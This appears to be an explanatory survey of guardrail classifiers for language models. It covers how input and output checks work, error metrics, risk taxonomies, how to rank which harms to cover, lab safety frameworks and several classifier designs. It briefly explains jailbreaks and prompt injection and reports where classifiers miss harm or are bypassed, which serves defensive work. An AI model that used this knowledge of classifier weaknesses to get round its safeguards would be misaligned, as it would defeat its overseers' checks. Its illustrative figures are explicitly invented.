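# Guardrail models for large language models: choosing, routing and tuning specialised threat classifiers

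## What a guardrail model does and where it sits

A guardrail model is a classifier that reads what goes into or comes out of a large language model and decides whether that content is safe. Most guardrail models also name the kind of harm when they flag something as unsafe, such as self-harm or violent crime. The guardrail model is separate from the model that answers the user (the protected model), so an operator can replace either one and keep the other. *Safeguarding large language models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) uses the broader term "guardrails" for any mechanism that keeps a language model within prescribed bounds, including these classifiers.

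### One request, from prompt to answer

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper on Meta's guardrail model of the same name, includes an example that can illustrate both input and output checks. A user asks a chatbot how to buy a tiger in America. For the input check, the application sends the question to the guardrail model before passing it to the protected model. The question breaks no rules, so the guardrail model returns "safe" and the application passes the question on. The protected model replies that the user should go to the zoo and steal one. For the output check, the application sends the question and answer together to the guardrail model before showing the user anything. The guardrail model returns "unsafe" with the category criminal planning, so the application withholds the answer and shows something else.

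An output check would have caught this exchange, which an input check alone would have let through. But with only an output check, an open request for help with a zoo robbery would reach the protected model, and the operator would pay for an answer nobody would see. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA, gives the same two reasons for checking both sides and adds that some products run only one of the checks.

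An application can often hide the delay from the input check by running the check while the protected model is already at work, but the output check has to wait for output. Operators who stream answers, showing them piece by piece as the model writes them, must therefore either hold text back until the check has finished or show it before it is checked. OpenAI, which offers developers a moderation service, warns in its documentation that the scores for a streamed answer arrive only after the whole answer has been generated.

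A guardrail model only returns a verdict, so the application's own code has to take the last step and act on it. OpenAI tells developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy. One reason is that a refusal that discusses harmful content can itself be flagged, so an application that deleted every flagged answer would delete some good refusals. The check can also fail to run, in which case the service returns an error instead of scores. The developer needs to decide beforehand whether the application should send an unchecked answer.

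### What the classifier receives and returns

Llama Guard is itself a language model, retrained to sort text, so it receives a written instruction. Inan and colleagues build the instruction from four parts: the list of risk categories, with a description of what is and is not acceptable under each; the role to judge, user or chatbot; the conversation; and the form that the answer must take. For an input check, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the conversation must leave out the chatbot's reply. For an output check it must contain both sides, because the user's question supplies context. ("Steal one" means little without the tiger.)

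The model returns one or two lines of text. The first line reads "safe" or "unsafe". If it reads "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories, so "S1,S2" means violent crimes and non-violent crimes. Meta's list has fourteen codes, ending with S14 for the abuse of code interpreters, which let a chatbot run programs.

A language model picks each word by assigning probabilities to the candidates, so the probability that a guardrail model's first word is "unsafe" can serve as a score between 0 and 1. The operator then chooses a threshold, as Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* (the model card for the third version) describes, and the application flags every item that scores above it. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* describes a wrapper that only looks for "unsafe" in the generated text and returns no score, so its users cannot adjust a threshold.

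OpenAI's service returns more: one overall flag, a yes or no for each category, and a score for each category. To get a single score from such a list, Inan and colleagues take the highest one:

overall score = max(score for category 1, …, score for category n)

An item's overall suspicion score is the highest of its category scores. These scores are not guaranteed to be correct. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the result depends on how well the model understands the categories and how accurately it predicts.

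### Refusals, keyword rules and frameworks

Most chatbots refuse some requests without a classifier because their developers trained them to. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) calls these trained-in limits embedded rails. Users cannot easily change them afterwards, and each new limit requires a large set of human-rated responses. With a guardrail model such as Llama Guard, the operator can rewrite the category list without changing the protected model.

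A keyword rule blocks any text that contains a listed word. It is simple to run and explain, but it cannot distinguish a threat from a remark about threats. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's moderation classifier, quotes a harmless sentence warning that people who threaten to kill immigrants go to jail. A rule that blocks "kill" near "immigrants" would block that sentence. Classifiers should do better, but they don't always. When Markov and colleagues tested their model before release, they found it had learned a faulty keyword rule of its own, giving high hate scores to text containing the "#" sign, probably because many of the hateful training examples were short tweets.

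NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA, sits between the user and the protected model and can combine rules with classifiers. Developers use it to write rules for the conversation, such as one that makes the bot deflect political questions. For each message, the toolkit has a language model reduce the user's words to a short standard phrase, finds or generates the next step for that phrase, and then has the model write the reply. In the 2023 version, these calls ran one after another, so a reply took about three times as long and cost about three times as much as a plain call. The toolkit also came with an input check and an output check, both of which prompted a general language model for a yes-or-no answer. Developers can add a dedicated classifier for these checks.

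Operators use several of these layers together because one layer can stop what another lets through. Rebedea and colleagues measured this on equal numbers of harmful and helpful prompts. Without the checks, gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, refused 93% of the harmful prompts. With both checks, the system blocked nearly 99% of them, along with 2% of the helpful ones. The checks therefore caught about six in seven of the harmful prompts that the model alone did not refuse. The test was probably easy, since it used the prompts with the highest harm ratings in the dataset, and borderline prompts are harder. Rebedea and colleagues advise against relying on the toolkit alone for safety.

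### A short history

One of the first systems of this kind was a free moderation service for developers, which OpenAI announced in *New and improved content moderation tooling* in August 2022. Some sources give the date as 2023, when the paper by Markov and colleagues appeared in conference proceedings. The classifier was a small GPT model with eight output layers, one for each category: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm, harassment, and severe forms of the first three.

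Llama Guard followed in December 2023. Inan and colleagues argued that existing moderation tools did not distinguish between what a user asks and what a chatbot answers; that each enforced one fixed policy; that customers could reach them only through a paid or rate-limited service and could not retrain them; and that they ran on small models. Meta's model had 7 billion parameters and six risk categories, was trained on 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, and was free to download. On Meta's own test prompts it scored 0.945 against 0.764 for OpenAI's classifier, on a scale where 1 means catching everything without a false alarm. On OpenAI's test set, Llama Guard scored 0.847 and OpenAI's classifier 0.856. Each classifier scored higher on its own maker's test, which is roughly what one should expect when each test follows its maker's definitions of harm.

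A later page of Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists eleven categories for Llama Guard's second version. The third version had fourteen, and the fourth also reads images. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* explains that OpenAI later replaced its classifier with one based on GPT-4o, a much larger model. The snapshot named in OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* dates from September 2024.

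Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* that one classifier cannot handle a long list of threats well, because different threats need different dividing lines between safe and unsafe. Their system uses a router to decide which of five small expert classifiers examine a conversation. The classifiers cover agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks.

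### Counting the errors

To compare any of these systems one needs labelled examples and a few ratios. Suppose that people have labelled 100 prompts as violence, self-harm or harmless, and that a guardrail model gives these verdicts (the numbers are invented):

| True label | Flagged as violence | Flagged as self-harm | Passed as safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 15 | 0 | 1 | 16 |
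| Self-harm | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Harmless | 5 | 3 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 4 | 76 | 100 |

Four measures treat the verdict as a plain safe or unsafe:

- Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the model flags: 16 / 20 = 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags: 8 / 80 = 10%. Some sources report specificity instead, which is the remaining 90%.
- Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful: 16 / 24 = 67%.
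- F1 combines precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73. It is high only when both are high.

The same F1 formula can be applied to each category separately. Violence has a precision of 15/20 and a recall of 15/16, so its F1 is 0.83. Self-harm has a precision of 1/4 and a recall of 1/4, so its F1 is 0.25. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the category scores, (0.83 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.54. Micro F1 applies the formula to the pooled category decisions. With 16 correct flags, 8 false ones and 4 misses, that gives (2 × 16) / (2 × 16 + 8 + 4) = 0.73. Violence dominates the sample, so micro F1 stays fairly high even though the model misses three of the four self-harm prompts. Macro F1 makes this failure easier to see because it gives both categories equal weight.

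Micro F1 equals the plain F1 here only because the invented model never confuses the two categories. If it had flagged one of the missed self-harm prompts as violence, recall would have risen to 85%, since the prompt would no longer pass as safe, but micro F1 would have dropped to 0.71, since the category is wrong. In practice the two scores can differ widely. Mo and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on their own fifteen-category benchmark, and without retraining it reached an F1 of 70% for safe against unsafe, a micro F1 of 14% and a macro F1 of 4%. The last two figures mostly reflect a mismatch between the model's categories and the benchmark's. After retraining on the benchmark's categories, the same model reached 70% micro and 69% macro. On data from sources it had not trained on, it fell to 46% and 29%, and the gap between those two figures suggests that it did much worse on some categories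 than on the common ones.

A classifier's precision depends on how much of the traffic is harmful. Meta's card for Llama Guard 3 reports a recall of 94.3%, a false-positive rate of 5.7% and a precision of 95.2% for English prompts. These figures are consistent only if a little over half of the test prompts were harmful. When Markov and colleagues randomly sampled OpenAI's traffic, only 3.4% of the samples had any undesired label. At that rate, a classifier with the recall and false-positive rate on Meta's card would have a precision of about 37%, so nearly two in three of the prompts it flagged would be harmless.

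The false-positive rate also varies with the harmless prompts used in the test. Mozilla.ai reports a rate of 2.8% for its Llama Guard wrapper on XSTest and 12.6% on OR-Bench, two benchmarks for unnecessary refusals.

### Coverage, delay and false refusals

*SoK* (2025), a systematic review of guardrails against jailbreaks (inputs written to make a model give help it is meant to withhold), scores each guardrail on security, efficiency and utility. For someone building the layer, security means coverage, or which harms, languages and formats the guardrail detects and how well. Efficiency means the delay and computing it adds, and utility depends on how many harmless requests the system turns away or downgrades (false refusals).

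Adding a classifier for a new kind of harm increases coverage, but it can also add delay and false flags. If three classifiers each flag 2% of harmless prompts, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they flag almost 6%. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't change the false-flag rate. Raising their thresholds lowers that rate but lets more harm through. The acceptable tradeoff depends on the product. Artificial Analysis suggests that a consumer chat service can tolerate a few misses to avoid interrupting harmless conversations, whereas a clinical tool should accept more false alarms because even a single miss may be unacceptable.

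## Deciding which risks to cover first

An operator who can't run a dedicated classifier for every harm has to choose which harms to cover first. The choice starts from a taxonomy, which is a list of risk categories with their definitions. Published taxonomies range from four categories to nearly a thousand labels.

### The lists in use

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, provides the closest thing to a common reference. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) set out thirteen categories, giving priority to harms that met at least one of several criteria, such as wide international agreement that the activity is illegal. *AILuminate* (2025) presents the next version, which sorts twelve hazards into three groups. Physical hazards can injure people. Nonphysical hazards probably won't, but they can encourage crime or harm individuals and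 society in other ways. The two contextual hazards, sexual content and specialised advice (such as medical or legal advice), are harmful in some settings and harmless in others. An operator can switch these two off, so a publisher of adult fiction, for example, doesn't have to run a classifier for sexual content.

Recent versions of Llama Guard use the MLCommons list with some additions. Some categories are much broader than others. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), a study of false alarms in guardrails that process images, reprints the definitions for one version, in which "non-violent crimes" covers personal, financial, property, drug, weapons and cyber crimes, while defamation has its own category.

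NVIDIA's guardrail models divide harms more finely. Artificial Analysis published the instructions for two of them. The first has 23 categories, including fraud, malware, manipulation, profanity and a vague one called "needs caution". The second omits the category "other", which leaves 22 and shifts the numbering, so S16 means fraud in one model and malware in the other. An application that stores only the codes will mislabel records when the operator swaps models.

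Google advertises only four categories for ShieldGemma, whereas *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) describes a family of small classifiers built around 996 labels, with 16 at the top level, 126 below those and 854 at the bottom.

Converting one list of risk categories into another loses information. Mo and colleagues had to relabel their examples when they merged nine datasets into fifteen categories. *SalamahBench* (2026), which maps Arabic safety datasets onto the MLCommons list, files topics such as human rights and controversial historical events under "others (non-harm)". A team that built its guardrail on the converted labels would lose topics that the original dataset's makers chose to track.

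### One request under six lists

A user might ask a chatbot to write a text message that appears to come from a bank and gets people to enter their passwords. Every operator would want to stop this, but its label depends on which list of categories the operator uses. *Lost in Localization* (2025), the paper on the multilingual safety benchmark RabakBench, compares the categories of several commercial filters. Three of those filters appear below beside the lists already described. The placements are based on the published category names, and a model could classify the request differently.

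| List | Categories | Where the bank message falls |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (MLCommons list with additions) | 14 | Non-violent crimes |
| NVIDIA's longer list | 23 | Fraud/deception, and arguably criminal planning or illegal activity |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 13 | Illicit |
| Google's Model Armor | 4 | Dangerous content |
| Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety | 4 | None by name (hate, sexual, violence, self-harm) |
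| Opir, top level | 16 | Criminal activity, cybersecurity or information manipulation |

To compare Azure with the other filters, *Lost in Localization* counts serious misconduct under Azure's violence category, although "violence" does not describe fraud such as a fake bank message. An operator cannot tell from the category names alone whether Azure covers fraud and would have to test it.

### What a short or a long list costs

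A short list of categories groups risks that need different treatment. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) reduces the MLCommons hazards to seven categories. Some hazards, including child sexual abuse and weapons, had too little public training data to support their own category. Violence and weapons also share features that a classifier would look for, so the paper combines them into one category of physical harm. Under these categories, a threat to punch someone and a question about nerve gas can get the same label. The operator can't use the label alone to send the second to a human reviewer or set a lower threshold for it.

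Long lists of categories need more data for both training and testing. If a classifier catches about 80% of the harmful examples in a category, an operator needs roughly 61 such examples to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence. Twelve categories would therefore need about 730 examples, and Opir's bottom level would need over 50,000. Finer labels are also harder to assign correctly. Opir's largest model averaged a macro F1 of 0.80 at telling safe from unsafe on twelve datasets, and an accuracy of 0.54 at naming categories on seventeen. These scores use different measures and partly different data, so the difference between them doesn't show how much harder finer labels are. But category accuracy ranged from 0.26 to 0.94 across datasets, so an operator who routes or reports by category needs to know what accuracy to expect on their own data.

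A long list can also give some risks priority without anyone choosing to. Stepanov and Smechov had language models write 30 unsafe prompts for each entry in the taxonomy. Biological, medical and environmental harm has 177 bottom-level labels, while self-harm and suicide has 30, so the first category starts with about six times as many prompts, regardless of how often users raise either subject.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware, makes the best case for dividing risks into narrow categories. Its classifier works from 46 written policies with 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, the developers generated a harmless counterpart with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent, which should teach the model not to flag a prompt for alarming words alone. This only works if the subcategories are narrow enough to have a close counterpart.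 The smaller model missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones, averaged over seven benchmarks. These are the developer's own figures, and they don't separate the effect of the long list of subcategories from that of the rest of the training. Still, the design suggests a sensible compromise in which the subcategories organise the training data and the verdict names one of the 46 policies.

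### Attack methods are not harms

Some lists include attack methods, which don't belong in a ranking of harms. A jailbreak is a way of asking, and someone can use one to request malware, a fake bank message or a poem. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other material that the model will read, is also a method. If an operator lists "jailbreak" alongside "fraud", a jailbroken request for the fake bank message belongs in both categories, and a classifier that can return only one label has to leave out useful information.

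It is better to record separately what harm each item involves and whether it uses an attack method. Stepanov and Smechov do roughly this by giving jailbreaks a separate prediction task in which one input can have several attack labels, although their taxonomy also has a branch for attacks on AI systems. The two tasks differ in difficulty. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts labelled for both, Opir's largest model scored a macro F1 of 0.83 for toxicity and 0.66 for jailbreaks.

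A jailbreak detector adds some protection in every harm category that people attack with jailbreaks, so its value is the sum of what it adds across those categories. Operators should therefore not rank jailbreaks against a single harm such as self-harm, and the ranking below covers only harms.

### A procedure for ranking

Once the operator has switched off the contextual categories that the product doesn't need, four estimates are enough for a first ranking:

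priority = attempts × severity × uplift × gap

- Attempts is the number of harmful requests per million.
- Severity is the harm done if one of them leads to the outcome, in a unit that works for every category.
- Uplift is how far the protected model's help raises the chance of that outcome, compared with what the person could do without it.
- Gap is the share of attempts that other layers, such as trained refusals or a supplier's own filters, would let through.

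The product estimates how much harm a perfect classifier would prevent per million requests. Here it is for four categories, using invented numbers. A severity of 1,000 stands for one death.

| Category | Attempts per million | Severity | Uplift | Gap | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 50 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 40% | 200 |
| Self-harm | 500 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 20% | 100 |
| Fraud | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 50% | 50 |
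| Biological weapons | 0.01 | 10,000,000 | 0.1% | 30% | 30 |

Cyberattack ranks first and biological weapons rank last. Before acting on this ranking, the operator should vary each estimate and see whether the order changes. For example, fraud would tie with self-harm if fraud attempts were twice as common as assumed. The operator can check how common they are by labelling a random sample of traffic, and can measure the gap in existing protection by sending known harmful prompts through the current system and counting the harmful responses.

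Uplift for biological weapons is much harder to estimate. If it is 1% instead of 0.1%, the category's priority rises to 300 and it moves from last place to first. If it is 0.01%, the priority falls to 3. The ranking therefore depends on a guess that sampling traffic can't check. Sampling doesn't help estimate the rate of attempts either. If 10,000 randomly chosen requests contain no attempt, the true rate could still be as high as about 300 per million, 30,000 times the figure in the table.

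An operator who finds the three uplift values equally likely should average the resulting scores: (3 + 30 + 300) / 3 = 111. That average puts biological weapons second, ahead of self-harm, and nine tenths of it comes from the pessimistic case. A severe risk can therefore warrant an early classifier, even if it would rank lower on the central estimate, because nobody can rule out the pessimistic case.

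The formula leaves out false refusals, which matter most for rare categories because precision falls as harmful requests become rarer. At the rate in the table, a biological-weapons classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests would produce about 100,000 false flags for each real attempt. High priority is a reason to build the classifier, but not to block every request it flags.

### How the large laboratories rank

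OpenAI and Anthropic try to test for uplift instead of guessing at it. Each defines capability thresholds, which describe what a model could help someone do, and commits to stronger safeguards when a model reaches one.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a risk most closely if it meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
- OpenAI can measure the capability.
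- The harm is severe, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The outcome is "net new", so nobody could bring it about at that scale or cost with existing tools (OpenAI gives those of 2021 as an example).
- The harm is immediate or there is no feasible remedy.

Severity and "net new" correspond to severity and uplift in the formula. None of the five criteria concerns how often people try.

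Three areas qualify: biology and chemistry (which OpenAI treats as one), cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI gives priority to testing biological capabilities, because those threats are potentially more severe. Nuclear and radiological threats are only on a secondary list of research topics. The corresponding document at Anthropic is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 since July. For the domains where misuse is the main concern, the thresholds are roughly these:

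| Domain | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production cycle without human help | Lower: it significantly helps people with basic technical training to make weapons with catastrophic potential. Higher: it can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new ones |
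| Cybersecurity | The model automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal | No threshold |

Anthropic explicitly ties classifiers to its thresholds. At the lower threshold, it plans to keep classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which it trained on examples generated from written rules. At the higher threshold, it plans to extend protections at least that strong to a wider set of uses. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts these among the mitigations that Anthropic promises regardless of what its competitors do. Anthropic intends the classifiers to work alongside other defences. A plan from October 2024, which Anthropic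 (2026) still publishes on its policy page, listed in order access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring, and a procedure for detecting and patching new jailbreaks. The policy's table has no cyber row, so it neither requires nor rules out a cyber classifier.

OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development and commits to stop developing the model further until it has specified adequate ones. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since. These safeguards include trained refusals, safety classifiers and later review of suspicious use. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added probes for cyber abuse, which are small classifiers that read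 the model's internal activations.

For the next model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out Critical capability. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it improved the protections, and on September 1 it concluded that Astra had reached the threshold. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor refused 59%, though these figures cover only the model's refusals, not the classifiers around it. The order of events fits the averaging argument above, since OpenAI began strengthening its protections while the capability was still uncertain.

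In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its safety framework. The September assessment of Astra still used the April 2025 definitions. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI says it has since added safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage.

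### The dispute over everyday harms

People ask chatbots about suicide or use them for scams far more often than they use them to try to make a pathogen. An AI lab that builds dedicated classifiers for the rarest cases may leave the common ones to weaker tools. In the table of invented figures, self-harm and fraud together score 150, five times the central estimate for biological weapons, and their figures are easier to check.

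*Poly-Guard* (2025) offers some evidence that classifiers are uneven in this way. It tested guardrail models against safety policies from different domains and found that attacks succeeded less often on high-severity categories than on low-severity ones. In its Instagram tests, the average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation, which is common in fraud. The models also had much higher precision than recall, so missed harm was a larger problem than false alarms. These results don't show that the laboratories' priorities caused the gap, since severe requests may be easier to recognise and the models handled hate speech, an everyday harm, fairly well. Even so, an operator can't assume that a general classifier covers scams as well as it covers hate speech.

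The laboratories reply that their frameworks were never meant to cover everything. OpenAI says in a footnote that its safeguards also address lesser harms, and that it set a high threshold so that the worst risks would get proportionate attention. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, it pointed instead to rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

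In terms of the formula, this claim says that the gap is small for everyday harms because other layers already deal with them. This is reasonable for self-harm, where a person in distress needs a good answer more than a blocked one, and a well-trained model can give it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes safer handling of fraud, plans for violence and users under 18 as improvements in the model's behaviour, but it gives no figures for those categories and refers readers to the full system card. Without a measured miss rate for each category, an outsider can't tell whether the gap is small.

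There is a deeper disagreement about how to count harm. A thousand suicides spread over a year are as many deaths as a single attack that kills a thousand people. OpenAI's criteria exclude the suicides mainly because people died this way before chatbots existed, so the deaths are not "net new". That is a good reason to look for new dangers separately, but a weaker reason to spend less on old ones, because a chatbot can still make an old harm more common, and the uplift term includes that increase wherever it occurs.

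Most operators, unlike laboratories, don't have to settle this. A company that uses a hosted model from OpenAI or Anthropic gets the supplier's protection against the severe risks, so its own gap there is probably small. Its first dedicated classifier should usually cover the everyday harms its users are likely to meet. A company that runs an open model on its own servers has no supplier's filter, so it has to estimate uplift itself, starting with whether the model is capable enough for the severe categories to matter.

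## Choosing or training the classifier

Operators can download a guardrail model or train their own, and most of the available models follow one of five designs. The designs differ in what input the classifier takes, how it classifies that input, and how operators can change its rules. Suppose a company that teaches office staff to spot scams wants its chatbot to write sample bank messages, as long as each one is visibly labelled "training example". A general-purpose guardrail model will probably flag those requests as fraud. Depending on the design, the company may only need to edit a sentence to fix this, or it may have to retrain the model.

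### Fine-tuned generative guards

A fine-tuned generative guard is a language model trained further on labelled examples to write verdicts. Two examples are Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes versions of Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The model reads an instruction that contains the safety policy, nine risk categories and the conversation, then writes a severity level and a category. For a chatbot's answer, it also writes whether the answer is a refusal.

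Most guardrail models classify content only as safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard adds a middle level, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the application. The operator can count controversial items as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

The developers had few examples of this middle level, so they used disagreement between models to find more. They split their training data in half and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples, which made one model stricter than the other. Each pair then labelled the half it had not seen, and any item with conflicting labels was marked controversial. The technical report is inconsistent about which mix produces the stricter model, so anyone who copies this method should check.

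The choice of mode matters a great deal for prompts. These are the largest model's F1 scores, in percent, on the seven English prompt tests:

| Test | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation set | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |

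The Qwen team reports an average score of 90.0, using the better mode's result on each test. With one mode throughout, the average is 86.2 for strict and 86.3 for loose, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard-Qwen, an older guard with 7 billion parameters. The 90.0 is a fair estimate only for operators who have already worked out which mode fits their policy.

The mode matters much less for chatbot answers, where the two scores differ by less than two points on six of the seven tests. The Qwen team suspects that the makers of prompt tests disagree about risk, with some letting borderline prompts through because the protected model may well answer them safely, and others wanting to block them. On a test of toxic prompts, the largest model averaged 83.9 in strict mode and 43.9 in loose mode across 30 of the less common languages, so an operator who serves those languages should be wary of loose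 mode.

The scam-training company could switch to loose mode, but that would relax every other rule too. It could also reword the fraud category in the instruction, but that may not work because the developers trained the model on one fixed policy. Llama Guard 3, for example, did badly on Mo and colleagues' unfamiliar categories until they retrained it. The dependable fix is to collect examples of permitted and forbidden messages and train the model on them.

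Two of the Qwen team's methods would help with that. They wrote safe and unsafe prompts in pairs with the same structure, such as how to make a cake and how to make a bomb, so that the model would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of danger. They also generated unsafe answers with base models, which have not yet been trained to refuse, because finished chatbots rarely produce such answers. They labelled most of the 1.19 million examples by having several language models vote, a method that reached an F1 above 0.9 against human labels.

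### Checking an answer token by token

The generative version of Qwen3Guard classifies complete answers. For streamed answers, the Qwen team built a second version, which adds two small classifiers to the last layer of a Qwen3 model. One classifies the prompt once it is complete. The other classifies each token (a word or piece of a word) of the answer as it arrives, without reprocessing the earlier text.

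To train it, the developers needed to know where each unsafe answer became unsafe. They cut each answer off after every token, had several language models continue from there, and had the generative version judge the results. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, the token before the cut became a candidate for the start of the unsafe part. Because a harmless opening can often lead to a harmful ending, a separate model then read only the text up to the cut and decided whether it was already unsafe. The first token to pass both checks marked the start of the unsafe part.

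In use, the classifier flags an answer only after two unsafe or controversial tokens in a row, so a single odd score doesn't interrupt the answer. On 813 hand-labelled answers, the first flagged token fell in the right sentence almost 86% of the time. When the text also included the chatbot's reasoning, which is longer and messier, the classifier detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens about 67% of the time. Judging partial text is somewhat less accurate. On English answers, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 81.1, compared with 83.9 for the generative version of the same size.

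### Policy-conditioned classifiers

A policy-conditioned classifier takes the operator's rules as input each time it classifies content. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Google's ShieldGemma all work this way, but they are designed for policies of different lengths. Artificial Analysis published the policies it wrote for its comparison, which show these differences.

gpt-oss-safeguard works from a full policy document written for it. The policy distinguishes between requests for harmful content, messages that are themselves harmful, and benign mentions of sensitive subjects, as in news or fiction. It also lists nine kinds of violation, gives six short examples with the correct verdicts, and sets the output format. The classifier reasons about the message under this policy and returns "safe" or "unsafe".

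Granite Guardian takes a shorter criterion, such as whether a message requests content that a general safety filter should block, and answers yes or no. The operator can choose whether it reasons before answering. ShieldGemma takes a guideline of similar length. The guideline Artificial Analysis gave it covers more than the four categories Google advertises.

The scam-training company could add a sentence to such a policy allowing sample scam messages that carry a visible training label. It should also add one example of an allowed request and one of a prohibited request. Then it has to rerun its tests, since a new sentence can change the verdict on requests it wasn't meant to affect. For instance, the classifier might now allow a request for a real scam message from someone who promises to add the label later.

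There is little published evidence on how well these classifiers follow a changed rule. Artificial Analysis used one broad policy per classifier on all three of its datasets, and says future benchmarks should also test how well classifiers follow a policy supplied at run time. An operator who wants this design for its flexibility can test this by changing one rule, classifying the same few hundred messages again, and checking whether only the relevant verdicts change.

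### Reasoning before the verdict

Some guards write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. GuardReasoner, for example, works through whether the request is harmful, whether the chatbot refused it, and whether the answer is harmful. This can help with ambiguous requests, but every word of reasoning takes time to generate. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, present CoLaGuard, which does this work in the model's hidden states instead of in words. They compared three models with 8 billion parameters each on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor:

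| Model | Time per query | Tokens per query | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner (written reasoning) | 4,408 ms | 289.4 | 83.77 |
| CoLaGuard (hidden reasoning) | 342 ms | 12.9 | 83.78 |
| Llama Guard 3 (no reasoning) | 111 ms | 3.7 | 75.55 |

CoLaGuard matches GuardReasoner's macro F1, the unweighted average of F1 scores on ten tests, while running 12.9 times faster and using 22.4 times fewer tokens. It still takes about three times as long as Llama Guard 3. The version of GuardReasoner in this comparison lacks the final round of training on hard examples that its developers designed.

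A language model normally writes a token and then reads that token as its next input. CoLaGuard skips the writing. After it has read the conversation, it takes its hidden state, the list of numbers computed at the last position, and uses that as the next input. It repeats this for six steps and then writes the verdict. Because the underlying model learned to read words and not hidden states, Sai and colleagues mix the two:

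next input = α × hidden state + (1 − α) × predicted word

The predicted word is an average of the most likely next words, represented as numbers and weighted by their probabilities. During training, α falls from 1 to 0.6. Without the mixing, macro F1 was 81.82.

Sai and colleagues couldn't train the hidden steps directly, because nobody knows what a correct hidden state looks like, so they first taught the model to write its reasoning in full. Then they replaced the first written step with a hidden one, then the first two, and so on up to six, since about 80% of the training examples had six steps or fewer. In the last stage, they removed the remaining written reasoning from the longer examples.

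The table may overstate how much reasoning contributes to accuracy. When Sai and colleagues ran the finished model with no hidden steps, it still scored 80.92, so the six steps add just under three points. Much of its lead over Llama Guard 3 probably comes from its training data, which draws on several of the datasets behind the tests. WildGuard, a guard with 7 billion parameters that doesn't reason, averages 82.5 on the same ten tests, a little over one point below the model with all six steps.

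Hidden reasoning also gives a human reviewer no rationale to read. A written rationale can reveal that the model misread the rule, though it doesn't prove how the model reached its verdict. To add the scam-training exception, a CoLaGuard user would need new examples with written reasoning and have to repeat the staged training. Reasoning guards that also read a policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, avoid this retraining.

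### Small encoders

The classifiers described so far are built on models that generate text. An encoder reads the text in both directions at once and returns scores without generating text, so it can be much smaller. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters.

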